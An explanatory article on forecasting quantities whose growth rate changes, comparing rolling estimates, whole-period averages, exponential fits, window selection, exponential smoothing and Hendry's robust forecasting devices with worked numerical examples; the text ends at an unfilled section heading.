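# Forecasting when the growth rate is changing: recent rates, long averages and exponential fits

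## Growth rates and three ways to extend them

Many quantities grow by a percentage in each period rather than by a fixed amount. Examples include populations, infections in an epidemic, the sales of a young firm and the computing power used to train AI models. Forecasters usually estimate the growth rate from past data and assume that it will continue. If the rate has been steady, all sensible methods give about the same estimate. When the rate has been changing, the forecast depends on whether the forecaster extends the rate of the last few periods, the average rate over the whole record, or a curve fitted to all the data. Because growth compounds, these forecasts can differ by a factor of two or more within a year.

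### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Write y(t) for the value of the quantity in period t. Its growth rate in that period is the change in its natural logarithm:

g(t) = ln y(t) − ln y(t−1)

For small changes this is close to the ordinary percentage change, but the difference widens as growth gets faster. A growth rate of 0.10 means a rise of 10.5%, while one of 0.30 means a rise of 35%. Logarithms are useful because their changes over successive periods add up to the total change. A quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends a quarter below where it began, although the two percentages sum to zero. The changes in its logarithm are +0.405 and −0.693, which sum to −0.288, the logarithm of 0.75.

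The same definition works in continuous time. The documentation of epiprocess, a software package for epidemic data, defines the growth rate of a function f as its slope divided by its value, f′/f. This ratio equals the slope of log f.

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate. It equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. A quantity growing at 0.10 per quarter doubles in 6.9 quarters, and one growing at 0.30 per quarter doubles in 2.3 quarters.

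On a chart with a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. If the rate rises, the line bends upwards. On an ordinary scale, even growth at a constant rate bends upwards, so it is hard to see by eye whether the rate has changed.

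### Three estimates of the rate

Suppose the record runs from y(0) to y(n). It then holds n + 1 observations and n single-period growth rates.

The *rolling estimate* is the average growth rate over the most recent k periods, recomputed as each new observation arrives:

rolling estimate = [ln y(n) − ln y(n−k)] / k

A small k makes the forecast respond faster to a change but also makes it noisier. Oracle's *Example* of linear approximation, a help page for its business software, applies a similar method in raw units, extending a straight line through August's and December's sales. Oracle advises caution because small changes in just two data points can greatly change a long-range forecast.

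The *whole-period average* is the same calculation with the window stretched to the full record:

whole-period average = [ln y(n) − ln y(0)] / n

Every observation between the first and the last cancels out of this formula, so a bad reading affects the result only if it is the first or the last.

The *exponential fit* uses every observation. The forecaster draws a straight line through the logarithms of all the data,

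ln y(t) = a + b × t

and chooses a and b by least squares, which means making the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope b is the estimated growth rate. Because the gaps are in logarithms, a 10% miss on a small early value counts as much as a 10% miss on a large late one.

Statistical agencies use both long-run measures. The World Bank's *Methodologies* page prescribes the least-squares rate wherever a series is long enough and an endpoint formula for population and the labour force. The Bank also warns that the least-squares rate need not match the actual growth between any two periods. *Calculation methods*, from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, also lists both measures.

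The word "exponential" causes confusion because it is used in several ways. Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. An exponential fit is a procedure that a forecaster can apply to any positive series, including one whose growth rate is far from constant. Exponential smoothing is a family of forecasting methods in which the weight on past data shrinks by a constant factor with each step back in time; "exponential" refers to the weights, and the forecast may be flat. The World Bank and UNCTAD also use "exponential growth rate" for the endpoint formula, which is the whole-period average above.

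When growth is roughly constant, the long-run measures agree. *Growth Models*, a chapter from a forecasting manual, uses the example of IBM's worldwide sales, which multiplied by 22 between 1947 and 1964. Its fitted line for those years has a slope of 0.182 a year, and the whole-period average is 0.183. When extended to 1965, 1966 and 1967, the line missed actual sales by less than 3% each year. The latest single-year rate would have done much worse, because sales rose by an unusual 57% in 1964. Extending that rate for three years gives a 1967 figure more than twice IBM's actual sales.

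### Where the forecast starts

A forecast needs a starting level as well as a growth rate, and the methods usually differ in the level they use. With the rolling estimate or the whole-period average, forecasters usually start from the last observed value and add the rate once for each period of lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). With the exponential fit, they usually extend the fitted line, which may be well above or below the last observation.

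Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, puts the contrast in terms of anchors. A forecast that adds the average past increase to the latest value is "always re-anchored on the last observed value", while a regression line is anchored at the centre of mass of the data, somewhere in the middle of the record. Nothing forces a forecaster to take the slope and the starting level from the same place, though. *Re-anchoring* keeps the fitted slope b but starts from the last observation, so that the forecast for h periods ahead is

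ln ŷ(n+h) = ln y(n) + b × h

*Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* (Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues, 2018) tested how the starting level affects forecasts of life expectancy at age 65 in eight European countries. The records began in 1960 and ended in successive years from 2005 to 2014, and the forecasting model stayed the same throughout. Starting from the model's fitted death rates for the final year gave an average error of 0.28 years of life one year ahead and 0.38 five years ahead. Starting from the last observed death rates cut those errors to 0.12 and 0.22.

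Re-anchoring reduced the error most where the fitted values had fallen behind the observed ones. In the United Kingdom, where life expectancy had risen faster in the last decade, the one-year error dropped from 0.56 to 0.13. In Belgium, where the model fit the recent years almost exactly, re-anchoring raised the one-year error slightly, from 0.10 to 0.14.

A forecast that starts from one observation also carries forward anything unusual about that observation. Stoeldraijer and colleagues measured how much the forecast for 2020 changed as they added each new year of data. Starting from an average of the last four or five observed years roughly halved these changes compared with starting from the last year alone, although the forecasts were less accurate. A government that sets the retirement age by such a forecast might well prefer the steadier version.

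### Which periods the fitted slope counts most

The statement in *Growth Models* that a regression on time weights all past data equally is true of the observations but not of the growth rates between them. The growth rates are what matter when the rate is changing.

The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the observations, and each observation's logarithm is the starting value plus all the growth rates up to that date. Substituting the second fact into the first and collecting terms turns the slope into a weighted average of the n single-period growth rates, in which the rate of period j has the weight

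w(j) = 6 × j × (n + 1 − j) / [n × (n + 1) × (n + 2)]

The part that varies is j × (n + 1 − j), which is smallest for the first and last periods and largest in the middle. With eight periods the weights, from oldest to newest, are 6.7%, 11.7%, 15.0%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 15.0%, 11.7% and 6.7%. The whole-period average gives each period 12.5%. The newest growth rate, which a forecaster would presumably care about most, therefore counts for about half as much in the fit as in the plain average, and exactly as much as the oldest. The problem gets worse with a longer record. With twelve periods the newest rate has a weight of 3.3% in the fit, against 8.3% in the average.

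This happens because faster growth in the last period moves only the last point, and slower growth in the first period changes only how far the first point sits below the rest. Faster growth in the middle raises the whole later half of the data relative to the earlier half, which tilts the line a lot.

The result appears in both economics and electronics. Peña (1995), in *Forecasting growth with time series models*, derived it for economic series. Rubiola, Lenczner and colleagues (2015), in *The Ω counter, a frequency counter based on the Linear Regression*, found the same shape in electronic instruments that measure a signal's frequency. An instrument that reads the signal only at the start and end of an interval gives every moment in between equal weight. One that runs a regression through many readings weights those moments by a parabola, which peaks in the middle at one and a half times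 the equal weight and falls to zero at both ends.

Rubiola and colleagues had good reason to want the parabola, because regression averages out the errors when the underlying rate is constant and each reading has its own independent error. By their formulas, a regression on 100 readings has about 6% of the error variance of the endpoint method. Regression also did better in a small simulation of growth rates. In *If the goal is to estimate, don’t throw out data*, Martin generated 10,000 series of random noise around a fixed level, so that true growth was zero. With ten observations, the fitted rate was within one percentage point of the true rate 64% of the time, and the endpoint rate 48% of the time. Martin concludes that one should use regression and all the data. He is right for series like these, but their true growth rate never changes.

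The best way to weight past growth rates depends on that assumption, as Peña showed by comparing the regression with two other standard models of a growing series. In one, growth varies at random around a fixed average, each shock to the level is permanent, and the best estimate of future growth weights all past growth rates evenly, as the whole-period average does. In the other, the growth rate itself wanders, with no fixed average, and the best estimate gives the most weight to the newest growth rate.

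Choosing how to average growth involves judgement even when nobody is forecasting. Kakwani (1997), in *Growth Rates Of Per-Capita Income And Aggregate Welfare*, argues that every mechanical formula for average growth contains hidden value judgements about welfare. Grinis (2017), in *Trend Growth Durations & Shifts*, objects to averaging over arbitrary periods when growth is unstable, and proposes first splitting the record into distinct episodes.

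### A series whose growth rate triples

A made-up series with no noise shows how much the methods' forecasts can differ. It starts at 1 and has a growth rate of 0.10 per quarter for eight quarters, then 0.30 for four quarters. Its natural logarithm is then 8 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.30 = 2.0, so the series stands at about 7.4.

The rolling estimate over the last four quarters is 0.30, and the whole-period average is 2.0 / 12 = 0.167. The exponential fit has a slope of 0.155, which is below the average because the last four quarters have a combined weight of 27% in the fit, against 33% in the plain average. The table extends each of these rates by four quarters and compares the results with two possible futures. The series will reach 24.5 if the new rate lasts and 11.0 if the old rate returns.

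| Method | Estimated rate per quarter | Forecast four quarters ahead | Error if the new rate lasts | Error if the old rate returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling estimate, four quarters | 0.30 | 24.5 | none | +123% |
| Whole-period average | 0.167 | 14.4 | −41% | +31% |
| Exponential fit, re-anchored | 0.155 | 13.7 | −44% | +25% |
| Exponential fit, line extended | 0.155 | 10.0 | −59% | −9% |

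In the last row, the fitted line is at 5.4 at quarter 12, although the series has already reached 7.4. The line's forecast for the next quarter is 6.3, a fall of 15% in a series that has never fallen, and its forecast for the quarter after that is still slightly below 7.4. This low starting level is why its forecast of 10.0 is below both futures. That forecast is the closest of the four if the old rate returns, but only because the line's slope is then too steep, which partly offsets the low starting level.

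A longer lead time widens the gaps. Eight quarters ahead, the rolling estimate gives 81 and the extended line 19.

The table can't show which method is best, because the ranking reverses from one future to the other and the twelve quarters of data are the same in both. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the new rate will last with probability p and that otherwise the old one will return at once. The expected growth rate is then 0.10 + 0.20 × p. Using the rolling estimate amounts to setting p at 100%, using the whole-period average to setting it at 33%, and using the fitted slope to setting it at 27%. The last two values are simply the weights that the formulas put on the last four quarters, and they reflect no judgement about the series. To choose p deliberately, and so to have a best method, a forecaster needs some view of why growth sped up or of how long such changes have lasted in similar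 series.

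## How much of the past to use

A rolling estimate with a small k reacts quickly but is noisy. A larger k averages out more of the noise, but if growth has been speeding up or slowing down, some of the data reflects a rate that no longer holds. Statisticians call the scatter from noise *variance* and the systematic error from outdated data *bias*. Increasing k lowers the variance and raises the bias, so there is usually a value of k that minimizes their combined error.

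### The best window under a steady drift

Suppose that the growth rate rises by c each period, and that the logarithm of each observation contains a random measurement error with standard deviation s, independent from period to period.

The rolling estimate subtracts one reading from another and divides by k. The difference between two independent errors has a variance of 2s², and dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k²:

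variance = 2s² / k²

The bias comes from the drift. The average of a steadily rising rate is the rate in the middle of the window, about k/2 periods ago. Since then the rate has risen by about ck/2, so the estimate is too low by that amount. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

mean squared error = 2s² / k² + c²k² / 4

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to k to zero. This gives 4s²/k³ = c²k/2, so k⁴ = 8s²/c² and

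k = (8s² / c²)^(1/4)

With s = 0.10 (measurement errors of about 10%) and c = 0.01, the best window is the fourth root of 800, or about 5 periods. The table shows how the errors in the estimated rate change with the window.

| Window (periods) | Error from noise | Error from drift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
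| 20 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The forecaster doesn't need to hit the minimum exactly. Any window from 4 to 7 periods has a combined error within about 8% of the lowest. In practice nobody knows c, but a poor estimate has a limited effect because k depends only on the square root of s/c. A forecaster who misjudges that ratio by a factor of four misses the best window by a factor of two.

Fitting a least-squares line to all the readings in the window gives the same bias as using only the two endpoints, but a lower variance. In the five-period case, this reduces the combined error from 0.038 to 0.035. That reduction is small compared with the increase in error from using ten periods instead of five.

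### When growth itself is irregular

In the calculation above, all the noise is measurement error. But in many series the measurements are accurate and growth itself is erratic. A firm that loses a large customer, for example, has a bad quarter and then grows from a lower base, so the shock permanently changes the level of the series.

Let q be the standard deviation of such shocks to the single-period growth rate. The rolling estimate averages k of them, which gives a variance of q²/k. Doubling the window now only halves the variance, whereas with measurement errors it cuts the variance to a quarter. Minimising q²/k + c²k²/4 gives

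k = (2q² / c²)^(1/3)

For q = 0.10 and c = 0.01, the best window is about 6 periods, almost the same as before. The difference is larger when the drift is slow. If c is 0.001, the best window is 27 periods with shocks to growth and 17 with measurement errors of the same size.

Comparing neighbouring growth rates can help show whether the noise in a series comes from measurement errors or lasting shocks. A reading that is too high raises one growth rate and lowers the next by the same amount, so measurement errors tend to make high growth rates alternate with low ones, while lasting shocks do not cause this reversal.

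### After a break

In a break, the rate changes suddenly and then stays at its new value. Discarding all the data from before the break can be a mistake, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. The older data bias the estimate but also reduce its variance, and the reduction can outweigh the bias.

A simple case shows when. Suppose that the growth rate changed by d, that the forecaster has b periods of data since then, and that shocks to growth have standard deviation q. A window of k periods that reaches back past the break contains k − b old periods, and the old rate makes up that share of the average:

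mean squared error = q² / k + d² × (k − b)² / k²

The error is lowest when the old periods make up a fraction q² / (2bd²) of the window. If this fraction is 1 or more, the forecaster should use the whole record.

With four quarters of data since the break, a change of 0.05 in the rate and shocks of 0.10, the best share of old data is one half, which gives a window of four old quarters and four new ones. This window has a combined error of 0.043, against 0.050 for the four new quarters alone. In the twelve-quarter series of the previous section, where the rate rose by 0.20, the same noise would give a best share of 3%. That is less than one quarter's worth of data, so the forecaster would do better to drop the old data completely.

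As a rule of thumb, at least one period from before the change in the rate is worth keeping if the change is no larger than the usual random variation from one period to the next. A change that small is hard to notice, so if the break is clear on a chart, the earlier data are probably of little use.

The formula needs the date and the size of the break, and the date is often very uncertain. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the methods for finding it. In the standard theory, a longer record gives a more precise estimate of where the break falls as a fraction of the record, but not of the date itself. When the break is small, one common method gives confidence intervals that contain the true date less often than they should. Another method's intervals are accurate, but in some settings they can cover the entire record, even when the break is very large. The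 usual test for a break at an unknown date also excludes dates near each end of the record, so it can't find a break in the latest few periods, where breaks matter most to a forecaster.

One way around this problem is to average the forecasts from several windows. In the example with the change of 0.05, the average of the estimates from four, eight and twelve quarters has a combined error of 0.039, lower than that of any single window, because it gives the old quarters some weight but less than the new ones. Averaging doesn't solve the problem when the break is large. With the change of 0.20, the same average has an error of 0.085, compared with 0.050 for the four new quarters alone.

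### Choosing the window from the data

A forecaster who has no good estimate of the drift or the break can use the record to help choose the window. The simplest method is cross-validation. The forecaster holds back the last part of the record, say a quarter, forecasts those periods with each candidate window, and keeps the window that gave the most accurate forecasts. This assumes that the rate will keep changing about as much as it did in the part held back.

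Inoue, Jin and Rossi proposed a different criterion in 2017, which Djogbenou (2026) describes and extends in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*. The ideal window would be the one whose forecast is closest to the forecast made with the true current coefficients. Those are unknown, so the method estimates them by fitting a regression over a long pilot window, with coefficients that can change linearly over time, and taking their values at the latest date. It then picks the shorter window whose ordinary forecast is closest to the forecast made with these estimates. For a single growing series, the equivalent would be to fit a parabola to the logarithms, take its slope at the latest date, and choose the k whose rolling estimate is nearest to that slope.

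Djogbenou studies a model that condenses many series into a few common factors and forecasts from those. He finds that, for a window of R periods out of a record of T, the squared error has one part that shrinks as 1/R and another that grows as R²/T². These parts vary with window length in the same way as q²/k and c²k²/4 above. A third part depends on the number of series, because the forecaster has to estimate the factors too.

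He then tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets in each of several settings, and compared its typical error (the root mean square) with that of a forecast from the full record. With 100 series and records of 100 to 500 periods, the results were:

- When the coefficients jumped halfway through the record, the error was 44% to 47% of the full-record error.
- When they drifted gradually, it was 51% to 58%.
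- When they stayed constant, it was 100% to 104%.

The version that treats the factors as if they were observed data, as the 2017 criterion does, reduced the error less, to between 48% and 61% after a jump and between 63% and 69% under drift.

The method therefore forecasts much better after a change and only slightly worse when nothing has changed. But the simulated changes were huge. In the break setting, one coefficient tripled and another quintupled. Djogbenou also allowed no window shorter than 40 periods, even in the shortest records. A forecaster with twelve quarterly readings has too little data to choose a window this way and will have to rely more on judgement.

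### A controlled test of old and recent breaks

It is hard to measure how much a break worsens forecasts of real data, because nobody can see how the series would have gone without it. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, avoided this problem by generating each series twice, once with a break and once without. They simulated five sets of 300 monthly series, each with 144 observations, and used three methods to forecast the last 18 months. The break was a sudden shift in the level of the series, three times the median standard deviation of the series.

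The methods differ in how much of the past they use. A seasonal rule repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, so it uses only the last 12 months. A small neural network reads the last 18 months. The exponential smoothing method fits the whole history but can give recent months more weight. In the table, an error of 1 equals the seasonal rule's average error over the earlier part of the series.

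| Time of the shift | Seasonal rule | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |

A shift six years back didn't increase the seasonal rule's error and barely increased the neural network's, because it lay outside the data they use. Old shifts slightly increased the error of exponential smoothing, which uses the whole record. But after a shift six months back, the error of exponential smoothing rose by only about a fifth, while the seasonal rule's more than doubled and the neural network's almost tripled. So a method can use the whole record and still recover quickly, as long as it doesn't weight all periods equally. With only one month of data after the shift, all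 three methods failed badly.

These numbers don't apply directly to growth rates. After a shift in level, a series goes on much as before, but when the growth rate changes, a forecast that keeps the old rate gets further from the truth every month. Sprangers and colleagues also work for the company that makes the software, although the pattern is what one would expect from how each method uses its data.

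### Why errors grow with lead time

So far the target has been the growth rate. When the target is the level, the error in the forecast's logarithm is the error in the rate multiplied by the number of periods ahead. If the estimated rate is too low by 0.03 per quarter, the forecast for the next quarter is about 3% too low. The forecast for eight quarters ahead is too low by 0.24 in logarithms, so the actual value is 27% above the forecast.

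Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors should grow if the true rate is constant. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the shocks stay in the level. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that rate from the latest observed cost. The forecast for h years ahead then has two sources of error. The new shocks of the next h years add up to a variance of hK². The estimated rate has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the rate by h multiplies its variance by h². Together:

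error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The two terms are equal when the lead time equals the number of past changes used to estimate the rate. At longer lead times, most of the error comes from the estimated rate. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error in multiples of K.

| Lead time | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | Rate known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
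| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The number of past changes used hardly matters for forecasting next year's value, but using 16 instead of 5 cuts the error of a forecast twenty years ahead by a third, as long as the growth rate is constant.

If the rate drifts, a third error joins these two. Let the rate keep rising by c per period, and let the forecaster use a window of k periods. After h periods the forecast is too low by

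c × h × (h + k) / 2

With c = 0.01 and k = 5, this is 0.03 one period ahead and 0.52 eight periods ahead, where the actual value is 68% above the forecast. Of the 0.52, 0.20 comes from stale data in the window. The other 0.32 comes from drift after the forecast, which no choice of window can remove. To avoid it, the forecaster would have to predict how the growth rate will change, which would make the forecast worse if the drift stopped.

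### Farmer and Lafond's backtest

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with a backtest, which makes forecasts using only the data up to a past date. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The set includes transistors, solar modules, polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer, and its trends range from about −0.01 a year for carbon black to −0.84 for DNA sequencing. The noise tends to be larger where costs fall faster, so fast trends are harder to measure from a few years of data. A technology whose costs fall at a rate of 0.10 a year has yearly shocks of about 0.10, and one at 0.50 has shocks of about 0.40.

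For each technology and each possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond used the average of the last five yearly changes to forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts, which are far from independent because many share past data or future years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond built simulated copies of the whole data set, ran the same backtest on them, and compared the results.

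The errors grew with lead time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that the shocks are not independent, and a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to be followed by another. This correlation makes forecast errors accumulate faster, whereas measurement errors would make fast and slow years tend to alternate. When Farmer and Lafond added the correlation to the model, the predictions matched the errors well from 1 to 20 years ahead. However, they set the strength of the correlation to fit those same errors, so the match is limited evidence for the model. Direct estimates from the individual series suggested a much weaker correlation, but the series are too short to estimate it well.

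The shape of the growth matters more for the choice of window. If the rates had drifted steadily, the squared errors at long lead times would have grown much faster than h². Farmer and Lafond found no strong support for any pattern other than their own. Their data contain several clear breaks in trend, but they judge these to be "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast".

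Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to solar module prices. From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, they estimated a rate of −0.10 a year with shocks of 0.15. At that rate, the price falls to about 18% of its 2013 level by 2030. With the correlated shocks, the standard deviation of the error over those 17 years is about 1.0 in logarithms, against an expected fall of 1.7. They therefore put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, a possibility that simply extending the trend would not have shown.

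Including a cause of the trend doesn't necessarily remove the errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this kind of forecast with one based on Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. Both used five past changes. In the large majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### The case for a long record

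If the growth rate is constant, a long window gives an unbiased estimate, and discarding data only makes it noisier. Dropping half the record doubles the variance of the estimated rate when the noise is in growth itself, and quadruples it when the noise is in the measurements. A forecaster who switches to recent data after every apparent change will often react to chance, and the resulting errors are largest at long lead times.

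Technology costs seem to fit this case fairly well. Farmer and Lafond used five past changes only because short windows allow many test forecasts. When they repeated the backtest with 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes, the errors fell each time the window grew, roughly as they would if the rates were constant. The pattern continued up to 35 changes, but only five technologies had records long enough for that test.

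One reason to discount this result a little is that Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies had improved significantly, and excluded the rest. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then climbed back would tend to be excluded, but a forecaster at the ten-year mark could not have known to leave it out. The 13 excluded series include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. The selection therefore favours steady trends, and so favours long windows, although Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results are not sensitive to which series they include.

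The best amount of past data to use can be different for economic series. In *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, Hassler and Pohle (2019) backtested forecasts of inflation and financial market volatility, two quantities whose past values influence them for a long time. Earlier work had generally used all the available data, but a medium-sized rolling window seemed to forecast best. Hassler and Pohle attribute the medium window's advantage to slow changes in how the series behave.

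## Forecasts that correct themselves after a miss

With a rolling window, an observation counts fully until it drops out and then doesn't count at all. Forecasters can avoid this by keeping a running estimate of the growth rate and, after each forecast, moving it toward the actual rate by a fixed share of the miss. Such an *error-correcting forecast* adapts to a change in the growth rate without anyone having to find the date of the change, but only after the change has caused a miss.

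### Exponential smoothing of the growth rate

The rule for updating the estimate is

new rate = old rate + b × last miss

where the last miss is the latest observed growth rate minus the old estimate. The share b lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the slope of the fitted line, for which statisticians use the same letter. If b is 0, the estimate never changes. If b is 1, the forecaster always extends the latest growth rate.

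This rule is exponential smoothing applied to growth rates. Applying it repeatedly gives the latest growth rate a weight of b, the one before it b(1 − b), the one before that b(1 − b)², and so on. With b = 0.3, the first four weights are about 30%, 21%, 15% and 10%.

In the earlier twelve-quarter example, the growth rate was 0.10 for eight quarters and then 0.30 for four. Suppose the estimate is 0.10 when growth speeds up, b is 0.3, and each forecast starts from the latest observation. The first miss is 0.20, which raises the estimate by 0.06 to 0.16. The next miss is 0.14, which raises the estimate to 0.202. Over the next two quarters, the estimate rises to 0.231 and then 0.252. It closes 30% of the remaining gap each quarter, so about 24% of the original gap is left after four quarters.

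Extending the rate of 0.252 for four quarters gives a forecast of 20.2. That is 17% too low if the new rate lasts and 84% too high if the old one returns. The four-quarter rolling estimate did better in the first case and worse in the second, but its window happened to start exactly at the break, which would rarely happen in practice.

### What a larger correction costs

A larger b closes the gap faster, but it also makes the estimate react more to chance. If growth has independent random shocks with standard deviation q, the variance of the smoothed rate is

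variance = q² × b / (2 − b)

This equals the variance of a rolling estimate over (2 − b)/b periods, or 5.7 periods when b is 0.3. The table shows the typical error in the estimated rate for shocks of 0.10, both after a long period of steady growth and four quarters after the break in the example.

| b | Average estimate four quarters after the break | Error when growth is steady | Error four quarters after the break |
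|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.023 | 0.133 |
| 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Going from 0.3 to 0.5 barely improves the estimate after the break and makes it more than a third worse in steady times. Unless breaks of this size are frequent, 0.3 is probably the better choice.

Measurement errors are a stronger reason to keep b small. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation s, the variance of the smoothed rate is 2b²s²/(2 − b). Raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 then multiplies the smoothed rate's typical error by 5.6, compared with 2.5 when the noise comes from shocks to growth.

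If the true rate drifts upward by c each period, the estimate never catches up. The misses grow until each correction equals c, which happens when the miss is c/b. With c = 0.01 per quarter and b = 0.3, each forecast for the next quarter eventually comes out about 0.033 too low. A long run of misses in the same direction suggests that b is too small or that the forecast needs a separate term for the drift.

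### Holt's method

So far, each forecast has started from the latest observation, as if that observation were exact. Charles Holt's method, which dates from 1957, also smooths the level. Inder and Snyder (1997), in *Trend Stability and Structural Change*, write it as a pair of corrections that use the same miss. In logarithms, the steps are:

forecast = old level + old rate

miss = observed value − forecast

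new level = forecast + a × miss

new rate = old rate + b × miss

The forecast for h periods ahead is the new level plus h times the new rate.

Several of the methods already described are special cases of this one. If a and b are both 0, the forecast is a straight line that never moves, like an exponential fit that nobody updates. If a is 1 and b is 0, the growth rate is fixed but every forecast starts from the latest observation, which is re-anchoring. If both are 1, the forecaster extends the latest growth rate from the latest observation.

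Suppose a clerical error makes a reading 10% too high. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the level goes up by 0.10 and the rate by 0.03, so the forecast for four quarters ahead rises by 0.22 in logarithms. Halving a and b reduces this rise to 0.11.

The smaller shares also slow the response to a real change. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.15, the estimated level at the end of the twelve-quarter series is 6.6, although the series has reached 7.4, and the forecast for four quarters ahead is 17.5 instead of 20.2. The estimated rate is still almost the same as before, at 0.243, because the estimated level is below the actual one, which makes the misses larger and offsets most of the reduction in b.

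### Equilibrium correction

In economics, the "error" in an *error-correction model*, also called an equilibrium-correction model, is the gap between a series and the value implied by its estimated long-run relation to other series. The model forecasts that this gap will close, but it does not adjust for the forecaster's earlier misses.

Take the amount of money that people hold relative to their spending. If the ratio is above its long-run value, the model forecasts slow growth in money until the ratio is back to normal. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio in the previous quarter, m its long-run value, G the normal growth rate of both money and spending, and λ the share of the gap that closes each quarter:

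growth of money = G − λ × (r − m) + random shock

Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, analyses what happens when the long-run value shifts but the forecaster keeps using the old one. In his numerical example, λ is 0.1, the long-run value rises by D = 0.5, and the random shocks have a standard deviation of 0.015.

Before the shift, the ratio is at its long-run value, and the model correctly forecasts growth of G on average. In the first quarter after the shift, people start to build up their holdings, and money grows by G + 0.05. The forecast is still G, which is 0.05 too low.

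The ratio is now 0.05 above its old long-run value but 0.45 below its new one, so money grows by G + 0.045 in the second quarter. The model still uses the old value, so it forecasts that the ratio will fall back towards it and that money will grow by G − 0.005. The miss is again 0.05, and the forecast has moved in the opposite direction to the data.

The misses continue because the true equation contains m + D where the model has only m. The other terms cancel, so the forecast misses by an average of λ × D every quarter until someone re-estimates the model. In forecasts many quarters ahead, these misses add up, and the error in the log of the money stock approaches 0.5.

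### Adding back the last miss

Hendry, with Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle, has developed *robust devices*, forecasts that recover quickly after a shift. One of the simplest repeats the latest growth rate. Another keeps the equilibrium-correction model but adds its last miss to the next forecast. This gives the same result as differencing the estimated model, or using it to forecast the change in growth from one quarter to the next.

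Adding back the miss works because the shift affects consecutive misses equally:

last miss = λD + last shock

next miss, uncorrected = λD + next shock

next miss, corrected = next shock − last shock

The effect of the shift cancels, but the forecast now also contains the last quarter's shock, so the variance of its error doubles. The table shows the average misses in Hendry's example, in percentage points of quarterly growth. A positive number means the forecast was too low.

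| Quarter | Actual growth minus normal growth | Equilibrium-correction model | Latest growth rate repeated | Last miss added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First after the shift | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Second | +4.5 | +5.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fifth | +3.3 | +5.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Tenth | +1.9 | +5.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Random error around these averages | – | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

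All three methods miss by the full 5 points in the first quarter. The robust devices don't predict the shift any better than the original model does, so a forecaster who wants a warning has to look outside the series, for example at a planned change of law.

From the second quarter on, the mean squared error of the uncorrected model is about six times that of the robust devices. When nothing has shifted, it is about half theirs. Adding back the miss lowers the mean squared error if λD is larger than the standard deviation of the shocks. In Hendry's example, it does so on average if the forecaster is in the aftermath of an unrecognised shift more than about 9% of the time.

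The correction also makes forecasts worse after a one-off disturbance. If a strike or a reporting error distorts a single observation, the uncorrected forecast may miss only once, whereas the corrected one misses again in the opposite direction. In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015) derive the errors of a wider class of robust devices under several problems, including measurement errors and one-off impulses. An Oxford team that produced COVID-19 forecasts pointed out in a VoxEU article that the correction needs some control, because too much adaptability makes forecasts volatile. The problem is worse at long lead times, where any error in the rate adds up.

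Hendry concentrates on shifts in long-run relations because changes in the growth rate itself are usually small in economics, though he mentions China over the past half century as an exception. At 2.5% a year, growth is about 0.006 a quarter, so doubling it would add only 0.006 to the quarterly miss. In the twelve-quarter example, the error comes entirely from the change in growth. A forecaster who keeps using the old rate of 0.10 misses by 0.20 every quarter. Adding the last miss to the next forecast removes the error from the second quarter on, and is the same as smoothing the growth rate with b = 1.

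### A change in British banking law

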